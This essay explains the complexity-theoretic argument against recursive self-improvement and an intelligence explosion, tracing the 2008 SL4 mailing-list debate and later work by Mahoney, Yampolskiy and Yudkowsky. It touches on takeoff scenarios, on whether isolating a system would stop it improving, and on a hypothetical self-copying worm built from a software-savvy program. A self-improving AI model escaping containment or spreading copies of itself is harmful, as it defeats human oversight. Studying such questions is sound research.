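# Information-theoretic limits in the debate over an intelligence explosion

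## What is the complexity argument against self-improving AI?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence quickly rises far above the human level because AI systems take over the design of AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) pairs this passage with a similar forecast by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who expected a "rapid evolutionary process" once programs had a real capacity to improve themselves.

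In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or designs a better successor, which then does the same. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and people disagree about whether it would be rapid or slow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) studies the feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research. He finds that capability can climb towards a vertical asymptote only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

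The complexity argument is about whether a program left to itself can produce a successor much better than itself at all. This is a more basic question than Ord's, which is how fast the loop can run. Proponents of the argument start from a theorem about the lengths of computer programs. Roughly, they reason that no program can write a program more complex than itself, that a smarter program would have to be more complex, and that a self-improving program without outside help must therefore stall. This rough version contains one mistake and two assumptions, and finding them takes some mathematics.

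### Kolmogorov complexity

"Complexity" here means Kolmogorov complexity, which is defined relative to a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this computer output x. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, illustrates the definition with strings of zeros and random strings.

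A string of a million zeros is long, but its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is tiny because a program amounting to "print 0 a million times" produces it. That program needs only a short loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write in binary.

A record of a million coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has a K (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) of about a million bits. Each program outputs at most one string, and there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a million of the possible records has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record itself. For a typical record, no program is much shorter than one consisting of "print the following" and the whole list of flips.

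Kolmogorov complexity (K) doesn't depend on running time. Two programs of the same length count equally, even if one finishes in a second and the other takes billions of years. K also has little to do with how intricate something looks. A million digits of π look as random as coin flips, but a short program generates them, so their K is small.

The choice of universal computer changes K by at most a constant, because any such computer can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. No program can compute K for every string. Finding a short program for a string shows that K is at most that program's length, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists.

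Programs are strings too, so they have a Kolmogorov complexity, and the measure can be applied to AI systems that write other AI systems. A program with a hundred million lines of code has low complexity if some small program could generate all of them.

### The non-increase bound

Suppose that a program p, run on an input x, outputs q, which may itself be a program. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c

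where c is a constant that depends on the universal computer and not on p, x or q. To see why, take the shortest program for p and the shortest program for x, and put them behind a fixed instruction to recover both and then run p on x. The result is a program that outputs q, and its length is K(p) + K(x) plus the length c of the instruction. The shortest program for q cannot be longer than that.

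This is the non-increase bound. Hutter lists it among the basic properties of K and explains that transforming a string does not increase its information content. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) includes a version under the heading "rather trivial upper bounds", which is fair because the mathematics is easy. The difficulty lies in what people conclude from the bound.

A closed system is a computation that receives no input and no random bits after it starts. For such a system, the K(x) term drops out, leaving K(q) ≤ K(p) + c, so the output q can be more complex than the program p by at most c. Mahoney (2008) omitted this constant in *Is there a model for RSI?*, where he listed the claim that a program cannot output anything more complex than itself among the arguments against recursive self-improvement.

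It is false in that form. Peter de Blanc showed this a week later on the same mailing list, SL4, in a message that McCabe (2008) quoted in his reply. De Blanc imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself, except that each copy has a model number one higher than its parent's. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original. Some copy must therefore be more complex than the original, and the first such copy has a parent that is not, so that parent has built a machine more complex than itself.

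How far can the growth go? Applying the bound once per generation gives a poor answer, because each step allows another c bits and a billion steps allow a billion times c. A better method skips the generations in between. Write a program that contains the original program p, the number n, and a fixed instruction to run the line of successors n times and output the last one. Its length limits the complexity of the n-th successor:

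K(n-th successor) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + c′

where c′ is another constant. The whole allowance for growth, apart from the constant, is the cost of writing down the generation number. That cost is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. The first term is simply the number of binary digits in n. The second pays for marking where the number ends, which Hutter's definition requires because the computer has to read several pieces of program in a row. With the looser definition in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* the second term disappears, and K(n) is at most log₂ n plus a constant.

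For a billion generations, log₂ n is about 30 and the double-logarithm term adds about 10, which makes about 40 bits, not counting the constant. Forty bits is five bytes, enough to store five letters of ordinary text. A trillion generations would bring the total to about 50 bits, since doubling the number of generations adds just over one bit.

These few bits may also be useless. De Blanc's billionth copy adds nothing to the original except a serial number, and it is more complex only because a description of that exact machine has to include the number.

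The bound also applies when the successors change in interesting ways. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) describes a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the highest-scoring one after a set number of generations. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity is at most that of the program specifying the tournament and scoring rule, plus a constant, even though an onlooker would expect the organisms to become more and more intricate. Specifying a losing organism would take only about 146 more bits, enough to give its place in a list of 10⁴⁴.

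By contrast, Yudkowsky writes, a few million random changes made from outside the simulation would greatly increase its complexity, because an exact description of the result would have to include those changes. So a system counts as closed, for the purposes of the bound, only if it receives neither data nor random bits.

### The argument in steps

With the mistake repaired, the complexity argument goes as follows.

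1. The non-increase bound (a theorem): the n-th successor of a closed program exceeds the original in Kolmogorov complexity by at most log₂ n bits plus smaller terms.
2. The capability premise (an assumption): a more capable program must have higher Kolmogorov complexity.
3. The closure premise (an assumption): the self-improving system receives no information from outside after it starts.
4. The conclusion (which needs all of the above): the system gains little or nothing in capability, however many generations it runs through, and no intelligence explosion follows.

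The argument works only if the capability premise means that large gains in capability require large gains in complexity. Read literally, the premise requires only that a better program be more complex, even if by a single bit. The bound allows thirty or forty extra bits over a billion generations, so the conclusion would not follow if one bit could bring an enormous gain in ability. The definition of K does not guarantee the stronger premise, and Yudkowsky, who rejects it, treats it as a separate belief that someone must add to the mathematics.

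The closure premise is about how AI systems run and what they are connected to, so no theorem about K could establish it. Mahoney restricted his question in a similar way by excluding simulations in which agents receive external information on how to improve themselves. Critics reply that real systems take in data constantly. If the premise is false, the bound still holds, but it must again include the K(x) term, and the limit on the successor's complexity rises with the information that enters.

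### Legg's theorem

The strongest formal support for the capability premise is a result about prediction by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg concluded that, for a particular meaning of "powerful", a simple program cannot be a powerful general predictor.

In Legg's set-up, a predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. Each sequence is infinite and is the output of some program, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity. Legg gives the predictor unlimited computing time, memory and data. The predictor "learns to predict" a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right.

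This standard is lenient because the predictor may make a billion mistakes first, and nobody has to be able to tell which mistake is its last. The leniency makes the theorem stronger, because even a predictor that only eventually learns every sequence of complexity at most n must itself have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p always predicts wrongly. The first symbol is the opposite of p's first prediction, and each later symbol is the opposite of what p predicts from the symbols before it. A program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping its predictions, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than p. Now suppose that p eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Since p never learns the constructed sequence, that sequence must have a complexity above n, so p must have a complexity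 of about n or more.

Legg also shows that the figure is about right by describing a predictor of complexity n plus a term of order log₂ n that learns all these sequences. Almost all of its bits encode one number, the count of programs of length n or less that generate infinite sequences. The predictor runs all the programs of up to that length in parallel, waits until that many have produced enough symbols, and follows one whose output matches the data so far. In the limit, it settles on the right sequence. Legg similarly argues that when only complex predictors can learn an individual sequence, the extra complexity must be special information that no predictor could get from the sequence alone.

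Combining this result with the non-increase bound gives a version of the complexity argument that does not have to assume the capability premise. If a program's capability is the largest n for which it eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then a closed program of complexity k cannot, in a billion generations, produce a successor with capability above about k + 40, plus a constant. Legg argues that his result also holds for reinforcement learning, where an agent must predict rewards to collect them, and for complexity measures that account for computing time.

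But this definition measures capability by the worst case. A predictor fails Legg's test at level n if it misses even one sequence with complexity up to n, however well it predicts the others. His proof needs only one such miss, on a sequence built to defeat that predictor.

A predictor may do very well on sequences far more complex than itself. A program that always guesses 0 eventually learns any sequence that ends in unbroken zeros, even if the sequence opens with a long random string that makes it vastly more complex than the program. More sophisticated predictors can learn arbitrary repeating strings while still being far simpler than the sequences they learn.

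In a much stronger result, Legg describes one fixed predictor, of constant size, that eventually learns every sequence whose n-th symbol, from some point onwards, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that fits to predict the next symbol. The method is hopeless in practice, but the predictor has a very low Kolmogorov complexity and can learn sequences of any complexity, provided some program generates them within the time limit. That limit is generous, at about 10⁹⁰ steps for the 300th symbol. Only sequences that repeatedly exceed it can require a complex predictor, and Legg calls these "practically impossible to compute". If an AI system only has to learn sequences that some program can generate within the limit, his theorem gives no reason to think its complexity must grow with theirs.

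## Who first raised the argument, and how was it answered?

By 2007 Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, was applying Legg's theorem to self-improving software. On a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, he said Legg had proved that an agent cannot predict, and so cannot understand, a system more complex than itself. This overstates the theorem, which allows simple predictors to do well on many sequences far more complex than themselves.

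At this point Mahoney still allowed that programs might improve themselves. He reasoned that if a program can't understand a better successor, it has to experiment, and some of its modified copies will do worse than the original. Self-improvement would then be a kind of evolution, which worried him. He imagined a hacker taking a program that understands software well enough to find unknown security holes, and altering it to break into other computers and copy itself with small changes. He thought people would be no match for billions of copies of such a worm.

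It is unclear whether anyone before him had used a limit on complexity to argue against self-improving AI. General scepticism was certainly older. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that the idea of an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build one had failed for half a century. That poor record is empirical evidence and involves no theorem.

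The mathematician John von Neumann had an older and more hopeful view of complexity. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes his view that machines below a critical size could only build poorer machines, while above it each could build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Von Neumann died in 1957, eight years before Kolmogorov published his definition of complexity, and had some other notion in mind, so his claim only sounds like a denial of the non-increase bound.

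### Eight arguments on a mailing list

On 15 June 2008 Mahoney asked SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman intelligence, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement. He meant a simulated environment where agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and an outside fitness function picks the winners. This excluded the evolutionary process he had called self-improvement on the AGI list, at least when someone else chose the test. He also ruled out agents that receive external information on how to improve: "They have to figure it out for themselves."

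He then gave four arguments in favour of recursive self-improvement:

- People improve themselves by going to school, practising skills and reading, though he added that this arguably doesn't count.
- Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would give computers the power of a human brain within a few decades, or sooner with better algorithms.
- Making a machine more intelligent should be a straightforward hardware upgrade.
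- Evolution produced brains that can learn 10⁹ bits of knowledge from only 10⁷ bits of genetic information, so people are not too limited to understand their own code.

And four against:

- "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." (A Turing machine is an idealised computer, and algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity.)
- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart.
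- Nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200.
- He knew of no model of recursive self-improvement, in people, animals, machines or software, that did not work by evolution.

The complexity argument therefore entered the SL4 discussion as one line in a list, with no proof or source. Mahoney didn't present it as his own discovery, and his main point was that nobody had a model of self-improvement. He asked why anyone should believe that humans were about to do it if nobody could get even simple agents to improve themselves in a simulation.

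By Mahoney's figures, a brain that ends up with 10⁹ bits of knowledge has a hundred times more information than the genes that built it. The non-increase bound rules this out in a closed system, so nearly all of the extra information must have come in through the senses. Mahoney used the figures to suggest that a mind with room for a billion bits can cope with a ten-million-bit description of itself. But the brain is also an example of a small program that becomes far more complex by taking in data, which his rule excluded. Turing had proposed building an AI this way. In a 1950 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he compares a child's brain to a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", to be filled by education.

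### Who marks the exam?

Much of the early discussion skipped complexity and focused on the second and third arguments against, which are about testing. Stuart Armstrong, another subscriber, offered some models he called crude. He claimed to have shown separately that very simple agents could improve themselves by non-evolutionary means and that intelligence above the human level could be measured approximately. He admitted there was a "big hole" between these results, since nothing showed that such self-improvement was possible at the human level or higher.

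Mahoney replied on 20 June by tightening his rule. He explained that "figuring out for themselves" meant that the parent alone decides which of its children are fit. An agent that starts with an artificial handicap and removes it would qualify only if the handicapped agent could tell that its offspring no longer had the handicap. Even then, it could never surpass the original agent without the handicap. He also objected to tests such as winning an election or producing a hit film, because voters and cinema audiences judge those. They are collectively more intelligent than any one person, so the method could not exceed the intelligence of humanity as a whole.

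He then tried to build a model himself, using tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. One example is factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which anyone can check by multiplying the factors. Using such tasks is the natural way to avoid the objection that an agent able to recognise a smarter agent must already be that smart, because an agent can often confirm an answer it could never have found.

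In Mahoney's simplest version, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. He expected that after many rounds the survivor would play very well. He saw two flaws. A modified copy might reject the rules and kill its opponent after losing its queen, and the agents would eventually solve chess and have nothing left to improve.

Neither flaw involves Kolmogorov complexity, and the example counts against the complexity argument. Suppose the "random" changes come from an ordinary pseudo-random generator, a short program whose output only looks random. The tournament is then a closed system, and the non-increase bound implies that the champion after a billion rounds is at most about 40 bits more complex than the program that runs the tournament, plus a constant. If Mahoney was right about how the champion would play, a big improvement at chess needs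 almost no increase in complexity.

To get past the ceiling in chess, he considered tests that can grow without limit, such as factoring ever larger numbers. He objected that "there are no provably hard problems." In his view, people call a problem hard because many have tried it and failed, so an agent that solves it has only shown itself slightly smarter than that group. The quoted claim is false in general, since mathematicians have proved that some problems take any program an enormous time. But it holds for the problems he needed, which have answers that can be checked quickly. Nobody has proved that even one such problem is hard, and whether any are is the open question of whether P equals NP.

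A proof would not have satisfied Mahoney anyway, because a hard type of problem has many easy instances. For example, finding a set of integers in a list that add up to zero is hard in general, as far as anyone knows, but trivial if the list contains both 1 and −1. Somebody has to pick the hard instances, and Mahoney thought this took as much intelligence as solving them.

In his last attempt, the agents invented problems for each other and again fought to the death. He suspected that this would fail too, because a modified child is on average less intelligent than its parent, and he doubted that the contest would detect intelligence well enough to make up for the loss. He said the model might be simple enough to test in software.

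### De Blanc and McCabe

A subscriber named Mark Nuzzolilo raised the complexity argument on 22 June, when he proposed starting from the assumption that a machine cannot output a more complex machine. Peter de Blanc answered with his machine that copies itself and raises the model number by one each time. The core of his proof is a count.

Suppose the first machine has a complexity of 1,000 bits. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ machines can have a complexity of 1,000 bits or less, so at least one of the first 2¹⁰⁰¹ copies must exceed 1,000 bits. Some parent in the line must therefore have built a machine more complex than itself.

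The proof doesn't show which copy passes 1,000 bits or give a useful estimate of how soon it appears. But the same count shows that the line of copies eventually passes any level, so complexity in a closed system can grow forever. By the logarithmic bound, however, a gain of a million bits, about the size of a small photograph, would take something like 2^1,000,000 generations.

De Blanc's proof refuted the sentence in Mahoney's list but not the repaired argument. Two days later, Thomas McCabe called the proof correct but irrelevant, since the non-increase bound still holds. He raised two other objections, each to one of the argument's assumptions.

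His first point was that Kolmogorov complexity "isn't really what we care about". A billion PCs, he wrote, probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's. This estimate is cautious, because if the machines are identical, a full description needs only the description of one and the number one billion, which adds a few dozen bits. Yet a billion PCs are much more useful than one and have much more capacity for thought. The example counts against the capability premise, and it fits an item in Mahoney's own list in favour, the straightforward hardware upgrade. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because a billion PCs running a bad program may do nothing clever, but it does show that something valuable can increase a great deal while complexity hardly changes.

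McCabe raised the second objection as an aside, saying that the input to any real device will have a huge complexity anyway, "so the whole issue is moot". This denies the closure premise. He gave no figures and did not ask whether the input would be useful for self-improvement or merely highly complex, as random noise from a faulty sensor is.

### Code, data and what counts

Mahoney returned to SL4 on 14 September 2008 with a draft paper that tried to define recursive self-improvement rigorously and a program that he called a "(rather trivial)" example of it. Another subscriber, Denis (2008), objected the next day in *A model of RSI* that a program "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because there is no real difference between a program and its data.

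Denis's example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from peg to peg. The usual program for solving it keeps a list of moves still to make. The program that manages the list never changes, but someone looking at the list could see its instructions change and conclude that the program is rewriting itself. That observer is "watching the wrong program". Any self-improving system can be treated the same way, by writing one fixed program that steps through all the successors in turn and hands each task to the latest, so that the system no longer seems to rewrite itself.

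On 16 September, Mahoney conceded that his draft definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal, meaning one whose output would improve if it had more time to run. A program that prints as many digits of π as it can before a deadline is one example of a simple program with a goal. Mahoney asked how anyone could define recursive self-improvement in a meaningful way, and tried sorting examples.

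| Might count as self-improvement | Would not count |
|---|---|
| Accumulating knowledge on how to accumulate and use knowledge better | Machine learning |
| Books on how to write books | Human education |
| Computer-aided software engineering | Evolution |
| Computer-aided design of faster computers | Development of language and culture |
| Genetically engineering humans for larger brains | Economic development |

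He explained that he sorted the examples on the principle that recursive self-improvement uses no external information beyond what was available at the start. The agents doing the improving must know the goal, know how to compute it, and be able to test themselves or their offspring for progress. He thought that in the examples on the right, the agents and the larger system have different goals. A teacher's goals differ from a student's, and evolution selects for competitive fitness while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive.

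The left-hand column doesn't fit this principle well. Engineers who design faster computers measure how real chips behave, and anyone trying to engineer larger brains would learn a lot from experiments on living tissue. Both would be using information they lacked at the start. Applying the principle strictly would move most of the examples on the left to the right, but if it is loose enough to keep them where they are, it is hard to see why machine learning should be excluded.

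Mahoney's rule makes the closure premise of the complexity argument true by definition. A system that learns from data can't refute the argument, because it isn't an example of recursive self-improvement in his sense, but the argument no longer applies to such systems either. Good's original forecast did not exclude them. His ultraintelligent machine only has to design a better one, and may read, measure and experiment freely while doing so.

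In October Denis proposed a different account of self-improvement. The ideal problem-solver would find the shortest program that captures a problem, convert it into one that runs on the available resources, and run that. A system improves itself by carrying out these steps with less time and memory. Denis acknowledged that the first step is uncomputable in general, so the practical approach is to add knowledge about the problems that occur, which are far fewer than the mathematically possible ones. On this view Kolmogorov complexity does not limit most of the improvement, because it does not measure running time, and the rest comes from the kind of outside knowledge that Mahoney wanted to exclude.

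### The 2010 paper

Mahoney had ended his September message by asking how to express his idea as a property of Turing machines. He gave his answer in his 2010 paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*. Yampolskiy gives the definition in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, and it is roughly as follows.

1. A goal is a function G that gives every natural number a score.
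2. P(t) is the number that program P outputs when it receives t as its input and may run for t steps. If it hasn't finished by then, P(t) is 0.
3. P has the goal G if extra time pays off: beyond some point the score G(P(t)) never falls, and it always rises again eventually.
4. Q improves on P if both have the goal G, Q scores higher at some time limit, and P never overtakes it afterwards. (Yampolskiy's formula contradicts itself as printed, presumably through a copying slip, and this is the natural reading.)
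5. If a program receives −1 in place of a time limit, it outputs another program. P₁ is recursively self-improving if it outputs P₂, which outputs P₃, and so on without end, and each improves on the one before.

A trivial program can meet this definition. Let the score of a number be the number itself, so that higher numbers are better. Program Pᵢ outputs t + i, and responds to −1 by printing its own code with i increased by one. Given enough time to finish the addition, every generation scores exactly one point more than the one before it. This is de Blanc's machine with the model number added to the answer.

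Such examples show that recursive self-improvement in Mahoney's sense is possible, but he also proved that the complexity of Pₙ is O(log n), so it grows no faster than a constant multiple of log n. As in any closed line of successors, no information comes in from outside, since the only input, −1, carries none. Yampolskiy takes the result to imply that self-improving programs, though possible in theory, could gain only a "very limited amount of knowledge" in practice.

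That conclusion is fair if "knowledge" means facts about the outside world that do not follow from the original program, but it does not limit scores. If Pᵢ outputs tⁱ instead of t + i, each generation's lead over the last grows without bound as the time limit increases, while the programs are hardly more complex than before. The notation also treats the size of P₁ as a constant, however large it is, so a first program that already contained 10⁹ bits of knowledge would satisfy the theorem just as well as an empty one.

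Yampolskiy's definition is stricter than Mahoney's. It requires a recursively self-improving system to get better at improving itself, which the program that adds one point per generation never does. He expects that an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, would also fail to do this if applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more it would stop improving. The compiler would be improving itself without evolution or outside information, and it would stop because its methods could find no more savings, a reason unrelated to the non-increase bound.

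Yampolskiy also leaves open whether recursive self-improvement can happen in an isolated system or needs the internet, people or some other environment. Mahoney had settled this question by definition. Yampolskiy notes that the answer would affect how safely researchers could experiment with early systems.

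## Must a more capable mind be more complex?

In June 2008 McCabe gave the complexity argument two brief answers: Kolmogorov complexity isn't what people care about, and real devices take in plenty of it anyway. Yudkowsky developed the first answer at length in *Complexity and Intelligence*, a blog post of 3 November 2008. He granted that a closed system cannot gain Kolmogorov complexity, but denied that this puts any interesting limit on what the system can do. (Strictly, the system can gain the few bits needed to write down a generation number, but this doesn't affect his argument.)

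He thought the argument was persuasive mostly because of the word "complexity". People hear it, picture a machine with countless gears, and use the word to explain whatever they don't understand. Then they learn that mathematicians have proved something about a quantity with the same name. Manfred (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Complexity and Intelligence*, reintroduced the post to the forum LessWrong with the simple summary that the everyday and technical uses of the word differ in important ways.

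Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the universe. A program that computes all of it, from beginning to end, needs to contain only the laws of physics, which he guesses would take about 500 bits. Earth alone is far more complex. A program that outputs just Earth needs the laws plus directions for finding one planet among everything they generate. Yudkowsky reckons the directions to Earth in a big enough universe take about as many bits as a list of the positions of all its atoms.

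Yudkowsky's simulated tournament of 10⁴⁴ organisms doesn't need this extra information, because the phrase "the highest scorer" is enough to pick out the winner. Some people might object that the rules must have been as clever as the winner all along, since they determine it. Yudkowsky replies that the same reasoning would make Einstein's mother a great physicist. A strand of self-replicating RNA in a tidal pool may implicitly contain a whole future ecology, but the ecology can do much more in a given time.

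A program can also become more complex without becoming more capable. Adding a file of ten million random bits that a chess program never reads raises the program's Kolmogorov complexity by about ten million bits but doesn't change how it plays. Yudkowsky points out that changes made for a purpose add much less complexity than random ones, because a short statement of the purpose may be enough to describe them all.

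This shows that a more complex program isn't necessarily more capable. It doesn't refute the capability premise, which is the converse. To refute the premise, Yudkowsky needs an example of something very capable and very simple, and he offers one later in the post.

### The halting problem

He first considers a version of the argument that starts from a theorem about ability. The halting problem is the task of telling whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this for all programs, but a partial solver might be right about every program up to some size n. The theorem is that n is at most the solver's Kolmogorov complexity plus a small constant.

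The proof uses the same trick as Legg's proof about predictors. It constructs a program D that contains the solver S, runs S to determine whether D itself will halt, and then does the opposite of what S predicts. S cannot be right about D, so D must be longer than n bits. But D need only be a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for S, so n can exceed K(S) by at most a constant.

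A sceptic can argue that a closed system has a fixed complexity, which limits the halting problems it can solve. Since sensory input raises complexity, the sceptic would conclude that a system needs such input to keep getting better at mathematics.

Yudkowsky calls the last step a non sequitur. According to the theorem, solving every case up to size N requires a complexity of about N, but it does not follow that a more complex system can solve more cases.

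The sceptic's first step holds despite this criticism, because closed systems do have a ceiling. Yudkowsky argues that opening the system hardly raises that ceiling and that no mind is likely to get near it anyway.

To make the first point, Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether a program halts. An AI that watched it could solve problems that no closed system can. But unless the AI already had that kind of mathematical ability, it could not tell an accurate light from an inaccurate one. Its builders would have had to make it trust the light, and the light would have to happen to be accurate. Yudkowsky adds that no such light would be accurate in a universe that a program can compute.

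He thinks ordinary observation contributes even less to mathematics. If a brilliant proof appeared in the sky, a closed system with unlimited memory could already have listed that experience, along with every other experience it might have within some number of steps and its reaction to each. If it lacks other people to learn from, it could simulate a universe larger than ours and copy the books written there. None of this requires a significant increase in its Kolmogorov complexity. Looking at the real stars tells a mind where in the universe it is, but teaches it hardly any mathematics that it couldn't have found without observing anything.

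On the second point, Yudkowsky overreached. He measured a Turing machine's size by its number of states, which are something like the lines of a program. The theorem does not rule out a 500-state machine that solves the halting problem for machines of up to roughly 500 states. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine could solve it even for machines of up to 50 states.

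A reader named Boris showed that a machine with fewer than 500 states can solve the halting problem for all 50-state machines. A solver that contains the longest-running halting program up to a given size can run it, count the steps, and then run any other program up to that size for the same number of steps. If the other program hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Boris at first claimed that a solver for N-state machines needs only N states plus a constant below 100. He withdrew this for Turing machines, but cited a known result that fewer than 3N + 6 states are enough to print a number at least as large as the required count. For N = 50 that is under 156 states, and allowing another 100 for the rest of the solver brings the total to under 256.

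Yudkowsky conceded in a comment that began "drops dead of shock", and his post now points to the correction. He added that no superintelligence could obtain this machine, by thought or by observation, without using a method of reasoning that was bound to go wrong somewhere. When another reader asked what probability he would have given to the machine's existence, he said he was grateful not to have named one and guessed about 1 per cent.

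The correction slightly complicates his point about random bits. A few hundred extra bits can make a solver much more powerful if they are the right ones. But there is no general method for finding them or proving they are right, so a sceptic can't expect a camera or an internet connection to provide them.

### A civilisation in 400 bits

Yudkowsky's example of something both capable and simple is a program of about 400 bits that has unlimited memory and generates a universe much larger than ours. Life evolves on one of its planets, develops intelligence and science, and spreads through space. After an immense time, a network of superintelligences exchanges information across the whole universe. The program then sends them a problem, instructions for replying, and a threat to destroy their universe if the answer is wrong.

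By definition, this civilisation and everything it has ever learned have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 400 bits. A programmer who spent two months writing the program is far more complex, because specifying one particular human brain takes many more than 400 bits. Yudkowsky asks whether the civilisation or the programmer is more powerful. A single mind inside the civilisation would also be extremely complex, because a program that output only that mind would have to include its location. The original program doesn't need that information, because its question goes to everyone in the civilisation at once.

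Yudkowsky traces the civilisation's mathematical ability back to the physics in the program. The superintelligences learn by rules about what to conclude from what they see, including when to change the rules. They inherited these rules from earlier minds, who trusted arithmetic because it had never produced a contradiction. Evolution produced those earlier minds by keeping what worked, and evolution followed from the program's physics. All of this is induction from experience inside a sealed box. Yudkowsky doesn't see how people could do better, because our own universe appears to be just as tightly sealed.

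Nobody has written such a program, and 400 bits is a guess. The best evidence that one exists is our own universe, where laws that seem short led to intelligent life. Several readers doubted that the universe is so simple. One wanted to count the initial conditions and the time elapsed since then as well. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing the whole of space and time, so he didn't need to specify a particular moment. He added that the laws, understood this way, probably leave no initial conditions to specify.

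Another reader objected that random quantum events constantly create new information. Yudkowsky's description includes every branch of the quantum universe, so it does not have to record which outcome occurred in any one branch. If each event instead has only one outcome, determined by chance, a complete description of the universe would be enormously long. Even then, a short program might produce intelligence by using a pseudo-random generator, but our universe would be weaker evidence that one could.

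If the example works, it refutes the strong capability premise, that large gains in capability require large gains in complexity, but it doesn't remove the limit on solving the halting problem. Yudkowsky notes that someone could send the civilisation another 400-bit program, similar to the one that generated it, and ask what that program does. The civilisation might well be unable to answer.

He expresses the remaining limit using the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. Anyone who knew BB(100) could, given enough time, find out whether a given 100-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps. The numbers grow faster than any computable function. BB(5) is 47,176,870, which mathematicians proved only in 2024.

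Yudkowsky suggests that humanity's descendants, given infinite space and time, could work out the busy beaver numbers BB(n) up to n = 15 or perhaps 20. He is sure that they would not reach 100, because a Turing machine with fewer than 100 states could contain a civilisation as powerful as theirs. He therefore concedes that, if the known laws of physics are true, a self-improving mind without sensory input should not be able to work out BB(100) or surpass the mathematics of a civilisation whose size takes special notation to write down. (In this notation, 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high.) He allows that a mind running on a laptop might do worse, but that lower limit would come from the laptop. The theorems about closed systems establish only the higher limit.

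### Two ways to reject the argument

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked who held the view it attacked. The argument seemed "obviously silly" to this reader, because people and AIs receive sensory input and nobody would insist that self-improvement happen without it. Yudkowsky names no one in the post, although he mentions that some people who can write proofs about complexity promote the argument. Mahoney had at least listed it, and he did insist that agents improve without external information. A Twitter user later made the full argument in public, and *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes it.

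A reader might reject the closure premise because real systems are not closed, so the non-increase bound, though true, doesn't limit them. Yudkowsky instead rejects the capability premise, so his answer would apply even to a computer in a sealed room. He says the argument implies that an AI needs "a high-bandwidth sensory feed" to grow up, which he thinks is mistaken, at least for mathematics.

McCabe accepted both answers, but they have different consequences. If only the closure premise is false, a self-improving AI would stop improving without outside information. Opponents of a rapid takeoff could then ask how quickly useful information can come in. If the capability premise is also false, isolating the system would not necessarily stop it, and the answer to Yampolskiy's question about whether self-improvement can happen in isolation is "in principle, yes".

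A reader named Wei thought that Yudkowsky had been too dismissive of outside information and called this "an important error", though not one that affected the main argument. Wei's point was that an AI doesn't have to start out trusting the light in the sky if it can test it. Yudkowsky answered that it is very hard to check a verdict that a program never halts. He also argued that if the light worked by exotic physics, such as a loop in time, the AI could build a time loop inside itself and consult that without looking at the outside world. He concedes quite a lot with this second answer, because the AI would first have to learn by observation that the laws of physics allow time loops.

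Wei had a reply to the first. The AI can take a mathematical statement and write a program that searches through every possible proof of it and halts only if it finds one whose first bit is 1. The light indicates whether this program halts, which gives the AI the first bit of a proof. Similar programs give it the remaining bits, until it has a complete proof that it can check for itself. After checking enough of these proofs, the AI would have good reason to believe that the light was at least much more powerful than itself. Wei concluded that an AI should always watch for signs that the universe contains physics that can compute things it can't.

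### Time, memory and one particular world

In response, another reader, Scott, brought up the limits of real computers. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, some answers are much easier to check than to find, so a mind could learn things from its surroundings that it could never have worked out in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the discussion assumed unlimited finite computing power, and that otherwise "of course a larger environment can outsmart you mathematically".

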